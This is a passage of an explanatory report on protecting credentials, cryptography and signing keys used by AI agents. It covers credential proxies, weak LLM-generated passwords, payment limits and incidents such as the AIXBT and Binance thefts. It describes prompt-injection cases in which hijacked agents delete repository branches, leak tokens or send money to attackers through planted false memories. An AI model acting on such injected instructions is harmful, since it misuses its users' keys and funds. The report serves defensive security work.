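| What happens to a key repeated in a reply | The proxy masks it if it is a "custom secret" | Infisical's overview doesn't mention masking | The proxy doesn't change replies |
| What confines the agent | A microVM | Nothing, so Infisical advises adding a sandbox | OpenShell's sandbox |

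Docker has narrowed where its proxy inserts some keys. In August 2026, Docker's *Manage credentials* stated that the proxy replaced a custom secret's placeholder with the real key anywhere in a request to an approved site. A hijacked agent could perhaps have published the key by putting the placeholder in a public comment. According to the current version, the proxy replaces the placeholder only in chosen headers.

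Docker's masking recognises a custom secret in its original form and in three common encodings. It can miss a secret that a service splits across several fields, and it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which travel over a connection that stays open.

OpenShell had a more serious gap as of May 2026. Its profile for a service like GitHub lists the sites and programs that need that service's token. According to NVIDIA's *Providers v2*, this list affected which connections the sandbox allowed but did not yet restrict which requests could receive the token. If the sandbox could also reach another site, a hijacked agent might have sent the GitHub placeholder there and had the proxy fill in the real token. An attacker with an account on that site could then have collected the token, much as PromptArmor's attacker collected files from Cowork.

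A proxy that overwrites the agent's credentials can also prevent the Cowork leak. Agent Vault replaces any credentials the agent has attached with the right ones, so an upload with an outsider's key would go to the user's own account.

A credential proxy does not protect a second copy of the key. Docker warns that an agent can still read a `.env` file in the project folder, where developers often keep secrets, even in the mode that gives the agent a private copy of the project. Docker can also fetch a key by running a command on the host. It tells users to keep the programs involved out of folders that the sandbox can write to, because the agent could otherwise rewrite one and have it run with the user's permissions.

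### What OpenShell puts in environment variables

NVIDIA's pages are inconsistent about whether real keys enter the sandbox. *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026) says that the agent receives credentials as environment variables, but also that agent code never receives the real values. *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API* (June 2026) says that the real key stays out of the sandbox when an agent calls a model.

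NVIDIA's *Providers* explains that the environment variables exist but contain placeholders, which the proxy replaces with the real credentials in outgoing requests. *Providers v2* describes the same arrangement, as does NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* for NemoClaw, which runs on OpenShell. If the proxy detects a placeholder it can't replace, it rejects the request. If the administrator hasn't let the proxy decrypt traffic to a site, the site receives the placeholder instead of the credential.

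### Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions

Many services accept a token from anyone who presents it, so a thief who copies one can use it from another computer. HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* describes how teams commonly write long-lived tokens into environment files and pass them to coding agents. These tokens often give more access than one session needs, and some never expire.

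A short-lived token expires after minutes or hours, and a narrowly scoped token works only for certain resources or actions, such as reading one repository. OpenShell can keep a long-lived secret in its gateway, which exchanges it for short-lived access tokens that the proxy inserts into requests. NVIDIA's sample profile sets a maximum token lifetime of one hour and renews the token five minutes before it expires.

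In Agent Vault, an agent's session with the proxy can last 30 minutes, a week or indefinitely. If an administrator revokes a session, the agent loses access within about a minute by default. The agent holds the session token, so anyone who steals it and can reach the proxy can make the same requests as the agent until the session ends. For Agent Proxy, Infisical advised accepting connections only from the machines that run agents.

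Expiry and scope protect against different failures. If the stray token had been short-lived, it would probably have expired before PocketOS's agent found it. If it had still been valid, only a narrower scope would have prevented the deletion.

### How MCP binds a token to one server

Agents often connect to several remote MCP servers, each with access to a different account. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identifies OAuth as the main standard for linking these servers to users' accounts. With OAuth, a user authorises a program to access an account, and the program receives a token instead of the password.

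Since June 2025, the MCP specification has required each access token to name the server it is for. Suppose Ana connects her agent to a calendar server. The software making the connection requests a token for that server's address, and the authorization service issues one. The calendar server must reject tokens meant for any other server. If Ana also connects her agent to a malicious weather server, that server can't use the token it receives to read her calendar.

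The specification also forbids a server from passing the agent's token on to another service. If the calendar server needs data from Google, it must obtain a separate token for Google. If it reused the agent's token, Google could not distinguish the agent's requests from the server's, and one stolen token could give an attacker access to both services.

The token's scope, not this binding, determines what the agent may do on the right server. Authorization is also optional in MCP. The measurement study found 7,973 live remote servers. In a random sample of those that offered tools without authentication, it found a company's customer-management server that let anyone retrieve more than 5,000 internal records, including names and home or business addresses.

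For MCP servers that run on the user's computer, the MCP specification recommends taking credentials from the environment, which exposes them to the leaks described above. In Docker Sandboxes, a gateway on the host can hold MCP credentials and connect to the servers for the agent.

### A hijacked agent with a proxied key

Suppose Ana's agent has a proxied GitHub token that can write to the `shop` repository. The agent reads a bug report containing a prompt injection that tells it to send the token to a stranger. The agent can only send the placeholder, which is useless to the stranger.

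The agent then follows an injected instruction to delete a branch, a separate line of work in the repository, and sends GitHub an ordinary deletion request. The proxy recognises the sandbox and the destination and inserts the real token, so GitHub deletes the branch. According to Docker, an agent with a proxied GitHub token can use GitHub's API the same way it would from the user's own computer.

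The attacker has misused the key without stealing it. A stolen key would work from any computer until Ana revoked it, and her proxy would have no record of its use. With the proxy, the attacker can use the key only through the agent, only on permitted sites and only until Ana closes the session. Agent Vault also logs each request's method, site, path and result, which would help her find out what happened.

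Ana could configure Agent Vault or OpenShell to refuse DELETE requests, but GitHub would still accept branch deletions through a Git push or its GraphQL interface. Both use POST requests, which the agent also needs for harmless work. A rule based only on method and path can't distinguish a deletion from an ordinary change, but OpenShell can check the operation inside a GraphQL request.

A narrower token doesn't fully solve this either, because GitHub's permission to push commits also covers deleting branches. Ana's most reliable option is GitHub's branch protection, which can block deletions by any of these routes as long as her token can't change the protection settings.

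This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with the proxy in the role of Tymshare's compiler. A proxy that receives only the request can't distinguish one prompted by Ana from one prompted by the bug report. The same problem arises when an agent can request payment signatures made with a key it can't read.

Kenney and colleagues' ratings reflect this limit. They scored eight threats out of 25, based on likelihood and impact, before and after adding a vault that inserts keys outside the agent's reach. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements of the kind of product their company makes, not measured rates.

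### Vendors' claims and outside tests

Most of the evidence for credential proxies comes from the companies that sell them. An agent that never sees a raw secret can still leak any private data it retrieves with the proxied key, so Infisical's claim that such an agent "cannot leak anything" is too strong.

Kenney and colleagues tested a vault made by their employer, Corvic. In September 2026 they ran 16 checks in two experiments, and all had the expected security result. Code that contained no key made an authenticated request to GitHub. The vault did not send the key to three websites that repeat back the requests they receive, or to OpenAI's API, which refused the request for lack of authentication. The GitHub request is important because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing.

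One connection, to an economic data service, failed because the vault was set to send the key in a header, while the service required it in the web address. The failure didn't leak any keys.

The three websites that echoed requests in their replies were not supposed to receive the key, so the experiments don't show what happens when the intended service repeats the key in a reply. Kenney and colleagues also did not test redirects to other sites, OAuth token renewal or a compromised service.

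In an informal test of Docker Sandboxes published on DZone, a site for software developers, the writer found no API key in the agent's environment, even though the agent made authenticated requests. The sandbox's isolation held in all seven of the writer's checks. The writer also found that the network policy filters web requests by hostname. Such a filter would not prevent Ana's branch deletion.

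Infisical's overview and NVIDIA's provider documentation cite no outside security tests. Kenney and colleagues suggest running an established prompt-injection benchmark, such as AgentDojo, against an agent that uses a vault. This would measure how often an attacker can misuse a key that the agent cannot read.

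## Encryption, hashing and random numbers in code that agents write and run

A credential proxy protects existing keys. Coding agents also create new keys and passwords, and write code that encrypts customer records or stores logins. Mistakes in this code are hard to notice because it usually still runs normally. For example, a program that encrypts all messages with the same predictable key still decrypts them correctly, so its tests pass.

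### Random values and hashes written as text

An agent that needs a password can run a command that generates one with the operating system's random-number generator, or the model can write one itself. *Vibe Password Generation*, by the security company Irregular, shows how weak the passwords that models write are. Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation, and got the same 16-character password 18 times.

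Popular strength calculators put one of Claude's passwords at about 100 bits of entropy, which means that an attacker would need around 2¹⁰⁰ guesses. Irregular estimated 27 bits, or about 130 million guesses, from Claude's uneven choice of characters. Even that overstates the strength of the passwords in this sample, because an attacker who tried the most common one first would be right 36% of the time. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely text more likely, didn't fix this. At the maximum, the same password still came up twice in ten attempts.

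Every possible value must be equally likely when a secure random value is generated, but a language model is trained to predict the most likely next text. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of cases. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 statistical distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15.

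A model that writes a likely-looking hash without computing it will almost certainly be wrong. SHA-256, a standard hash function, puts its input through 64 rounds of exact arithmetic, and changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the result. A strong model might get the hash right by working through every step, but a library does this almost instantly and without mistakes. A wrong hash is easier to notice than a predictable password, because it causes an error when another program checks it, while the password works normally.

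Code can also produce predictable values. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that the strongest models can generate fairly good random numbers with tools, but warns that their code must not fix the seed, the starting value from which a generator computes its output. Programmers often fix the seed to make experiments repeatable, but a key made this way would be the same on every run. The code also needs a generator designed for cryptography, because an attacker who sees enough output from an ordinary one can often predict the rest.

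Coding agents can generate passwords with shell commands, but they don't always do so. In Irregular's tests, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran a proper command when asked to "generate" a password, but tended to write the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. Agents also create passwords without being asked, for example while setting up a database. Irregular gives no rates for these behaviours. It recommends telling agents to use a secure generator, but relying mainly on technical controls that block or replace passwords written by the model.

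### How often generated code misuses cryptography

Four studies from 2026 measured faults in cryptographic code that models wrote on request. Tianhe Lu of the University of Auckland led the first two. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues) tested Java, and *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues) tested Java, Python, C# and TypeScript. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues) tested Python, and *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang) tested Rust.

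| Study | Models | Programs | How the researchers found faults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Java | GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B | 1,080 per model with plain prompts, covering 12 security functions | CryptoGuard, a specialised checker, and manual review | Misuse in 36.6% of valid programs from GPT-5.5 and 58.5% from Llama |
| Lu and colleagues, four languages | Five small open models | 6,000 per model, from 200 prompts | Automated rules, with a manual audit | The secure choice in 46% to 64% of programs |
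| Manolov and colleagues, Python | Seven, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,250 per model, from 150 tasks | GPT-4o as a judge, with a manual audit of 210 programs | At least one flaw in 56% to 89% of programs |
| Elsayed and colleagues, Rust | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder | 240 in total | Their own rule-based checker, with manual confirmation | 56 programs compiled, and two of these had a critical flaw |

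These rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. *Many Repairs, One Direction*, for example, counts CBC, an older encryption method, as the secure choice because the alternative is worse. CIPHER counts encryption without a tamper check as a flaw, and CBC doesn't detect tampering by itself, so the same program could pass in one study and fail in the other.

CIPHER defines flaws most broadly, with 58 types. Some, such as keeping a password in memory for too long, matter much less than a fixed key. Its judge was right about 86% of the time in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest flaw rate and Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a much smaller model, had the lowest. This may partly reflect how much code each model writes, since a longer program has more places for a flaw.

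The Rust study's results depend heavily on what counts as a vulnerability. Its checker flagged 32 of the 56 working programs (57%) because they would crash if a cryptographic operation failed. An attacker could stop a service this way by sending it malformed data, but the crash wouldn't expose secrets. Only two programs had a flaw that would, one with a fixed key and one with a repeated nonce.

In the Java study, GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes in public-key encryption, signatures or random-number generation, but it often made mistakes in programs that derived keys from passwords, stored keys or set up encrypted connections. These tasks require several decisions that the request doesn't mention, such as how many times to repeat a slow calculation that makes passwords harder to guess. Llama did worse, and for six of the 12 functions, every valid program it wrote contained a misuse. In CIPHER,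 the most common problem was missing or faulty authentication, such as having no check for tampering. Mistakes with keys and nonces were also frequent.

There is less evidence from ordinary use. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched code from real ChatGPT conversations and found that many of the hashing problems came from MD5 and SHA-1, two outdated functions. It found only 17 cases of weak random-number generation in 3,032 conversations with code that used random numbers. But much of that code may have been for games or simulations, which don't need secure randomness, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models make this mistake in security code.

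### Prompts, examples and checkers

Asking for secure code sometimes helps only slightly. In CIPHER, it lowered the share of flawed programs from 74.2% to 71.7%. Manolov and colleagues suggest that models often avoid the mistake they are warned about but make others. In the Java study, a general instruction to write secure, modern code reduced GPT-5.5's misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points but Llama's by only 5.2.

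Giving the model relevant documentation and examples worked better. When Lu and colleagues added five passages found by semantic search to each Java request, misuse fell by 22 to 31 points for GPT-5.5 and 29 to 33 points for Llama. With passages only from a list of known mistakes, GPT-5.5 produced 1,016 valid programs without a detected misuse. The reviewers checked for the same types of mistake that the list described, so this doesn't show that the model would avoid others.

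Whoever runs a model can also adjust it directly. Lu and colleagues built 48,000 pairs of programs that differed in one secure or insecure choice for *Many Repairs, One Direction*. They compared each model's internal values as it read the two versions and extracted one pattern associated with the secure choices. Adding this pattern while the model wrote new code raised the share of secure choices by 5 to 15 points, but the share of programs that were both secure and structurally valid rose by only 2 to 10 points. Subtracting the pattern made the code worse, with Llama's share of secure choices falling from 62% to 33%. Someone who controls a model could therefore use this method to weaken the code it writes.

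All four studies judged the model's first attempt, whereas an agent can compile its code, run tests and try again. Retrying would probably fix many of the 184 Rust programs that didn't compile, but it wouldn't reveal a hard-coded key unless the tests checked for one. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the four studies, also ran with its reasoning turned off.

A harness could run a specialised checker after each change. Elsayed and colleagues built one that found 14 of the 18 flawed programs in a 20-program benchmark and raised no false alarms. CodeQL, a general-purpose security checker, missed both critical flaws in the generated Rust code and raised two false alarms.

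### What happens when a nonce repeats

AES-GCM is a widely used method of symmetric encryption that also detects tampering. For each message, the program supplies the key and a nonce, a value that must never repeat with the same key. The nonce is usually 96 bits long and doesn't have to be secret. Elsayed and colleagues point out that Rust's compiler can check a nonce's length but not whether the program has used it before.

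Suppose Ana's agent writes code that encrypts each customer's order in `shop` with a new random 96-bit nonce. Among n orders there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2⁹⁶ chance of sharing a nonce, so the chance of any repeat is about n²/2⁹⁷. After 2³² (about 4.3 billion) orders, that chance is about 2⁻³³, or 1 in 8.6 billion.

If the agent instead hardcodes the nonce, the second order will repeat it. Having the model write each nonce as text would be little better. If one value came up 36% of the time, as in the password test, any two orders would have at least a 13% chance of sharing a nonce.

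A repeat is dangerous because of how AES-GCM hides a message. It uses the key and nonce to compute a stream of bits, then combines the stream with the message by an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The same key and nonce always produce the same stream. With only four bits, two orders might look like this:

| | Original | Stream | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
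| Order A | 0110 | 1011 | 1101 |
| Order B | 0011 | 1011 | 1000 |

An attacker who has both encrypted orders can XOR them to get 0101. The stream cancels out, so this is also the XOR of the two original orders. If the attacker placed order A, which was 0110, they can XOR it with 0101 to get 0011, which is another customer's order B, without needing the key. Even an attacker who knows neither order learns which bits match, and can often work out more from predictable text such as field names.

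A repeated nonce also lets the attacker recover a value that AES-GCM uses to detect tampering. The attacker can then forge messages that the program accepts as genuine, even though the encryption key stays secret.

In the Rust study, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the program that repeated a nonce. The program used ChaCha20-Poly1305, a similar method. It got its nonce from a secure generator but then used the same nonce for two encryptions. The prompt had told the model to explain the method's most important security requirement before writing the code.

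### Raw algorithms, safe libraries and key services

Developers can prevent many of these faults by giving the agent fewer choices:

| Interface | What the agent's code supplies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw algorithms | The data, algorithm, settings, key and nonce | Any of the faults above |
| A library that chooses safe settings | The data and the key | The code may fix, leak or lose the key |
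| A key service or hardware module | The data and the name of a key | The agent may use the key for an attacker |

Google's Tink library chooses safe settings for the agent. The agent's code passes a message to an encryption function, and Tink generates the nonce and adds the tamper check. If Ana's agent had used Tink, its code would not have supplied the nonce, so it could not have repeated one. But the agent could still put the key in the project's source code, where anyone who can read the project could copy it.

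A key service removes this risk by keeping the key outside the sandbox. The agent's code sends the service data and the name of a key, such as `shop-orders`, and receives the encrypted result. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that does the same job. Cloud key services often store their customers' keys in these devices.

Large files usually need a separate data key. Amazon's Key Management Service, for example, directly encrypts at most 4 kilobytes at a time, so for a larger file it gives the program a new data key and an encrypted copy of that key to store beside the file. The agent's code holds the data key while it encrypts the file and could leak the key, but a leak would expose only the data encrypted with that key.

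Like the credential proxy, a key service can't distinguish a decryption request from Ana from one caused by a prompt injection. Narrow permissions reduce the risk. For example, an agent that makes backups needs to encrypt data but not decrypt it. It also shouldn't have permission to delete keys, because deleting a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. Amazon's service delays deletion by at least seven days, which gives users time to cancel.

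Key sizes are also best set outside the agent, because advice changes and a model may copy old code. RSA, a common form of public-key cryptography, is secure only if nobody can factor a very large number. In 2020, the largest such number publicly factored had 829 bits. In 2026, AI helped to factor one of 896 bits, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu and colleagues count a 1,024-bit RSA key as a misuse and use 2,048 bits in their secure examples. A company that creates all its keys through a key service can raise the minimum size there, instead of relying on each agent to know the current advice.

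### PromptLock and encryption as damage

Encryption can also lock people out of their own data. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. The security company ESET (2025) reported finding the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock, on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. ESET said it had not seen PromptLock in any real attack. NYU Tandon confirmed in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that it was a prototype by researchers at New York University.

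In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested a ransomware prototype on a simulated personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrote the encryption code during the run without human direction. On the server, encryption succeeded in 90% of runs with the larger model and 80% with the smaller one.

Across the three systems, the models found an average of 63% to 69% of the sensitive files the researchers had planted. The larger model often refused to extract their contents, but the smaller one refused less often. Refusals therefore offer limited protection when an attacker can choose the model.

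These results show that a model could carry out the damaging part of an attack on a computer the attacker could already access. Raz and colleagues didn't test how the program would get onto a computer, evade security software or spread through a network.

### Why withholding encryption functions fails

One response is to give agents no encryption functions, which can work if an agent has only a few fixed tools and cannot run code. For example, a customer-service agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds has no practical way to encrypt a company's files.

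Removing encryption from a coding agent's tool list doesn't stop it from encrypting data. If Ana removes a tool called `encrypt`, her agent can use the encryption programs already on her computer. If she removes those programs, it can download a library or write the code itself, as the models did in the prototype. The sandbox can't reliably block that code either, because it runs encryption like any other arithmetic.

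Withholding cryptographic functions from agents would also make legitimate work less safe. Package managers use hashes to check downloads, and web connections rely on encryption. An agent that had to write its own replacements would probably introduce faults that a good library prevents. Even poor encryption is dangerous in an attack, since an outdated algorithm that may protect secrets badly can still make files unusable.

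Limits on writable files are more effective. Suppose a prompt injection leads Ana's agent to try to encrypt every file it can find. Codex's default sandbox would let it change the files in `shop` but not her photos. A rule against encryption alone wouldn't protect the files in `shop`, because the agent could do the same damage by overwriting them with zeros. The main difference is that someone with the key can reverse encryption, which is why criminals can demand a ransom.

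A proxy that searches outgoing traffic for customer records can't recognise them if the agent has encrypted them first. OpenAI's agents moved encrypted data during the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Limiting what an agent can read still helps, because it can't send out a file that it was never able to read. Limiting which keys it can use protects data that is already encrypted, since an agent that copies encrypted orders but can't use their key learns very little from them.

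Backups that the agent can't change let Ana recover if these limits fail. A copy in the project folder would be encrypted along with everything else. A backup service that replaces old copies with new ones could overwrite the good files with encrypted ones, so Ana needs to keep earlier versions for longer than it might take her to notice the damage. If the backups are themselves encrypted, their key has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it.

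## Signing keys that agents use for payments and code

A user can change a weak password or restore a damaged file from a backup, but often can't take back a signature, because other people's computers may act on it immediately, for example by transferring money or installing a software update. Many web services also sign the access tokens they issue, so a thief with the signing key could forge tokens.

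Payments on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, are especially hard to reverse. Anyone who controls an account's private key can sign a transfer from it, and no bank can refund a mistake. Stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a fixed value, are a partial exception because the companies that issue them can freeze them.

Special hardware can stop anyone from copying a key, but it still signs whatever an authorised person or program submits. In February 2025, hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after tampering with the web page where its staff reviewed transfers. The staff approved what looked like a routine transfer but used their keys to sign a different transaction without knowing it.

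### From a proposed payment to a signature

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, offers wallets that let agents spend and trade without a person approving each transaction. Suppose Ana's agent wants to buy a $4 report on shipping prices with one of these wallets:

1. The agent sends the wallet service a request with the recipient and the amount. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), the model receives a reference to the wallet, its balance and a list of permitted operations, but never the key.
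2. A policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model, compares the request with the limits for one transaction and for the whole session. It can also check the recipient against an allowlist. The Paypers reports that Coinbase's system includes compliance screening of transactions too.
3. If the request passes, an enclave produces the signature. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer that other software on the machine can't read.
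4. The wallet broadcasts the signed transaction to the blockchain.

Eco adds that Coinbase splits the key into parts that can produce a signature together. Eco says the hardware is Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, while BlockEden.xyz says it is Intel's TDX. Like a credential proxy, neither can detect whether Ana wanted the report, so only the policy check in step 2 could stop a payment caused by a prompt injection.

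The policy engine also has to track the remaining budget accurately. If Ana has $50 left and the agent sends two $50 requests at once, a badly written engine could check both against the same $50 and approve them. HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a safer order, in which Amazon's payment service deducts the amount from the session's budget before signing and restores it if the signing fails. A prompt injection can't raise the limit, because the model has no part in enforcing it.

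Many agent payments are tiny, so spending limits can often be low. Eco cites 165 million transactions over x402, the payment protocol that Coinbase's wallets use. They total $50 million, or about 30 cents each on average.

Some products leave it to users to limit their agents' losses. Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, launched Agent OS in August 2026 to let agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on users' accounts. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) reports that Agent OS has no built-in loss limits and relies on limits that users set on subaccounts. A payment limit wouldn't fully prevent losses, since an agent can also lose money on bad trades. If the agent can't borrow, a subaccount holding $500 caps the total loss from payments and trades at $500.

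### A worked example with limits of $50 and $200

Suppose Ana limits her agent to $50 per payment and $200 a day. A prompt injection then makes the agent send as much as it can to an attacker, and Ana doesn't notice for three days. The agent can make four $50 payments a day, so she loses at most 3 × $200 = $600.

The daily limit determines this total. Without the $50 limit, the agent could send $200 in one payment each day, and Ana would still lose $600. The $50 limit forces the attacker to make 12 payments instead of three, which gives Ana more chances to notice. It also blocks large mistakes, such as a $150 order caused by a misplaced decimal point.

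The possible loss also depends on how the wallet counts days. If the limit resets at midnight and the attack lasts from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday, it covers parts of four days, and the loss could reach $800. A session limit protects Ana only if the agent can't start a new session each time it reaches the limit.

Ana could also allow payments only to recipients she has approved, such as her web host, her packaging supplier and an online marketplace:

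| What the hijacked agent tries to do | $50 and $200 limits | The same limits with approved recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Send $500 to the attacker at once | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send the attacker 12 payments of $50 over three days | Allowed, and Ana loses $600 | Blocked |
| Order $600 of unwanted boxes from her supplier over three days | Allowed | Allowed, though the supplier may give a refund |
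| Buy worthless goods from the attacker's shop on the approved marketplace | Allowed, up to $600 | Allowed, up to $600 |

The list reduces the direct loss from $600 to nothing, provided the agent can't edit it. As in the Cowork leak, the attacker in the last row has an account on a permitted service. Ana would need to approve individual sellers to block that attack.

Limits on amounts can also miss signatures that transfer control instead of money. On some blockchains, an account's owner can sign a permission that lets a program move the account's funds later. Signing it moves no money, so a policy that counts only payments would allow it. Ana's policy should therefore also list the kinds of transaction the agent may sign, and leave out permissions like this one.

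### What a merchant can verify from a signed mandate

A wallet's policy protects Ana, but a shop that receives an order from her agent needs evidence that she authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence as mandates, which are signed records of what a user has approved. The protocol doesn't move money, as Eco explains, so the payment can go through a card, a bank or a stablecoin.

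AP2 has two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers the items and purchase details, and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate authorises payment from a particular card or account. Either type can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one final purchase.

Suppose Ana needs 500 shipping boxes:

| Situation | Who signs | What the signature approves |
|---|---|---|
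| Ana is present at checkout | Ana signs closed mandates | These 500 boxes from this shop for $140 |
| Ana sets the task in advance | Ana signs open mandates | Any purchase of 500 boxes for up to $150 |
| The agent buys later on its own | The agent signs closed mandates | These 500 boxes from this shop for $140, under Ana's earlier conditions |

In an earlier version of the protocol, the merchant also signed the cart to guarantee that it would fulfil the order, according to PayPal. The customer then signed to approve it.

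When the shop receives the Checkout Mandate, it can check that the signature matches a key it accepts as Ana's or her agent's, that nobody has changed the contents since it was signed, and that the order matches the cart the shop offered. If the agent signed, the shop can also compare the order with Ana's conditions. AP2 requires ordinary deterministic code to do this validation, even if the shop also uses an agent, so a persuasive message to the shop's model can't make an invalid mandate pass.

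The shop can't verify that Ana made a good choice or understood what she signed. If a prompt injection on a product page leads her agent to buy poor-quality boxes for $149, the order still meets her conditions and the mandate is valid. Narrower conditions, such as a named brand or an approved shop, would help but would also give the agent less room to find a bargain.

When Ana is present to sign, her protection also depends on what she sees. Her shopping agent writes the mandate's contents, then obtains her signature through what AP2 calls a Trusted Surface. If a hijacked agent enters a price of $1,400, Ana can catch it only if that surface shows her the real contents and she reads them. The web page that Bybit's staff used did not show them the real contents of what they were signing.

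### False memories in agents that control wallets

Corrupted memory can also cause an agent to send money to the wrong person. Many agents save notes from earlier conversations and add relevant ones to the model's context later. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when an attacker plants a false note.

They first attacked ElizaOS, a framework for agents that can control cryptocurrency wallets and talk to people on several social platforms. An attacker on one platform got the agent to store a false record telling it to send transfers to the attacker's address. When a different user later asked for an ordinary transfer on another platform, the agent retrieved the record and sent the money to the attacker. The second user's request contained nothing suspicious, so a filter that checked only new messages would not have blocked it.

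Patlan and colleagues then built CrAIBench, a benchmark with more than 150 blockchain tasks, including transfers and trades, and more than 500 attacks. The models were much more vulnerable to false memories than to ordinary prompt injection. Security instructions and detectors designed for prompt injection gave only limited protection against false memories, probably because the model treats its memory as a history of what users have already said and agreed to.

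Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, worked better. It substantially reduced the success rate of attacks while preserving performance on single-step tasks. But much of what people want from agents takes several steps. Even a simple purchase can involve finding a product, comparing prices and paying. The attacks also worked outside finance, where corrupted memory led web-browsing agents to leak users' private information.

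Hiding the private key from the model doesn't prevent this attack. An agent that pays strangers on request also can't use a fixed list of approved recipients, but its harness could keep each user's memories separate and copy the recipient's address from the current request without letting the model rewrite it.

### How AIXBT lost 55.5 ether

In March 2025, an intruder stole 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, from AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency on X and had its own wallet. The intruder got into the dashboard that controlled the agent and queued two replies, which caused the agent's system to send the ether. Its developer, who uses the name rxbt, said that nobody had manipulated the AI model. The developer then moved the system to new servers, replaced its keys and suspended access to the dashboard.

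Access control on the dashboard failed first. Training the model to resist prompt injection wouldn't have helped, because the instructions arrived through its operators' channel. A separate limit on the wallet could have contained the damage. With Ana's limit of $200 a day, the intruder could have taken at most $200 before the developer noticed that day. This works only if the dashboard can't change the limit, since the intruder would otherwise have raised it first.

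### How attackers reached Binance's signing service

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group behind the Bybit theft, and North Korea denied the accusation. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) describes the sequence of events, based on Binance's incident report.

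In June, an engineer on the team that maintains Binance's wallets installed a tampered program while looking for an AI coding tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer. As part of the interview, the engineer ran a malicious coding test on a company computer.

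On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet engineers' computers. One of these computers held a token for deploying containers. Nine days later, the attackers deployed a container, ran a script in it and reached the service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers took 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* reports that they were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first theft.

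Binance's report doesn't explain what the AI tool was or how the attackers used it to control the engineers' computers, as HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* points out. The tool may have had permission to run commands on other employees' computers, which would make it a confused deputy, or it may have passed malicious files or instructions to the engineers. Each possibility would need a different fix, so the public account isn't enough to determine which of the tool's permissions Binance should have removed. Binance has since rebuilt the tool.

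Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers Binance's AI tool the only new part of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he said the other steps used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, stolen credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. This seems right, though the attackers could still have used AI to prepare. Even the step with Binance's tool may not have depended on the model's abilities, if the tool was useful mainly for its access.

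Segal recommends running a stranger's code only in a disposable virtual machine. That would probably have stopped the fake coding test from giving the attackers access to a company computer. Binance could also have kept the deployment token off the engineer's computer, or required a second person to approve each deployment to the wallet system.

The attackers used the signing service to start transactions "outside the normal withdrawal process", Binance said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used*. A stricter service would sign a withdrawal only if a separate system confirmed that a customer had requested it.

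The attackers also used the service to sign a kind of permission that payment limits can miss. Ethereum's EIP-7702 feature lets an account authorize a program to act for it. The attackers used it to give their own program partial control over one of Binance's wallets without obtaining the wallet's key. Binance removed this permission the next day. The permission can't explain the whole theft, since XRP runs on a different blockchain.

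*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (The National, 2026) quotes Gonçalo Magalhães of the security company Immunefi as saying that once attackers control software with signing permissions, "it doesn't really matter if the key itself is secure". The key's security still matters in one respect, because an attacker without a copy loses access when the company shuts the service down. But Binance's losses grew for hours before the shutdown.

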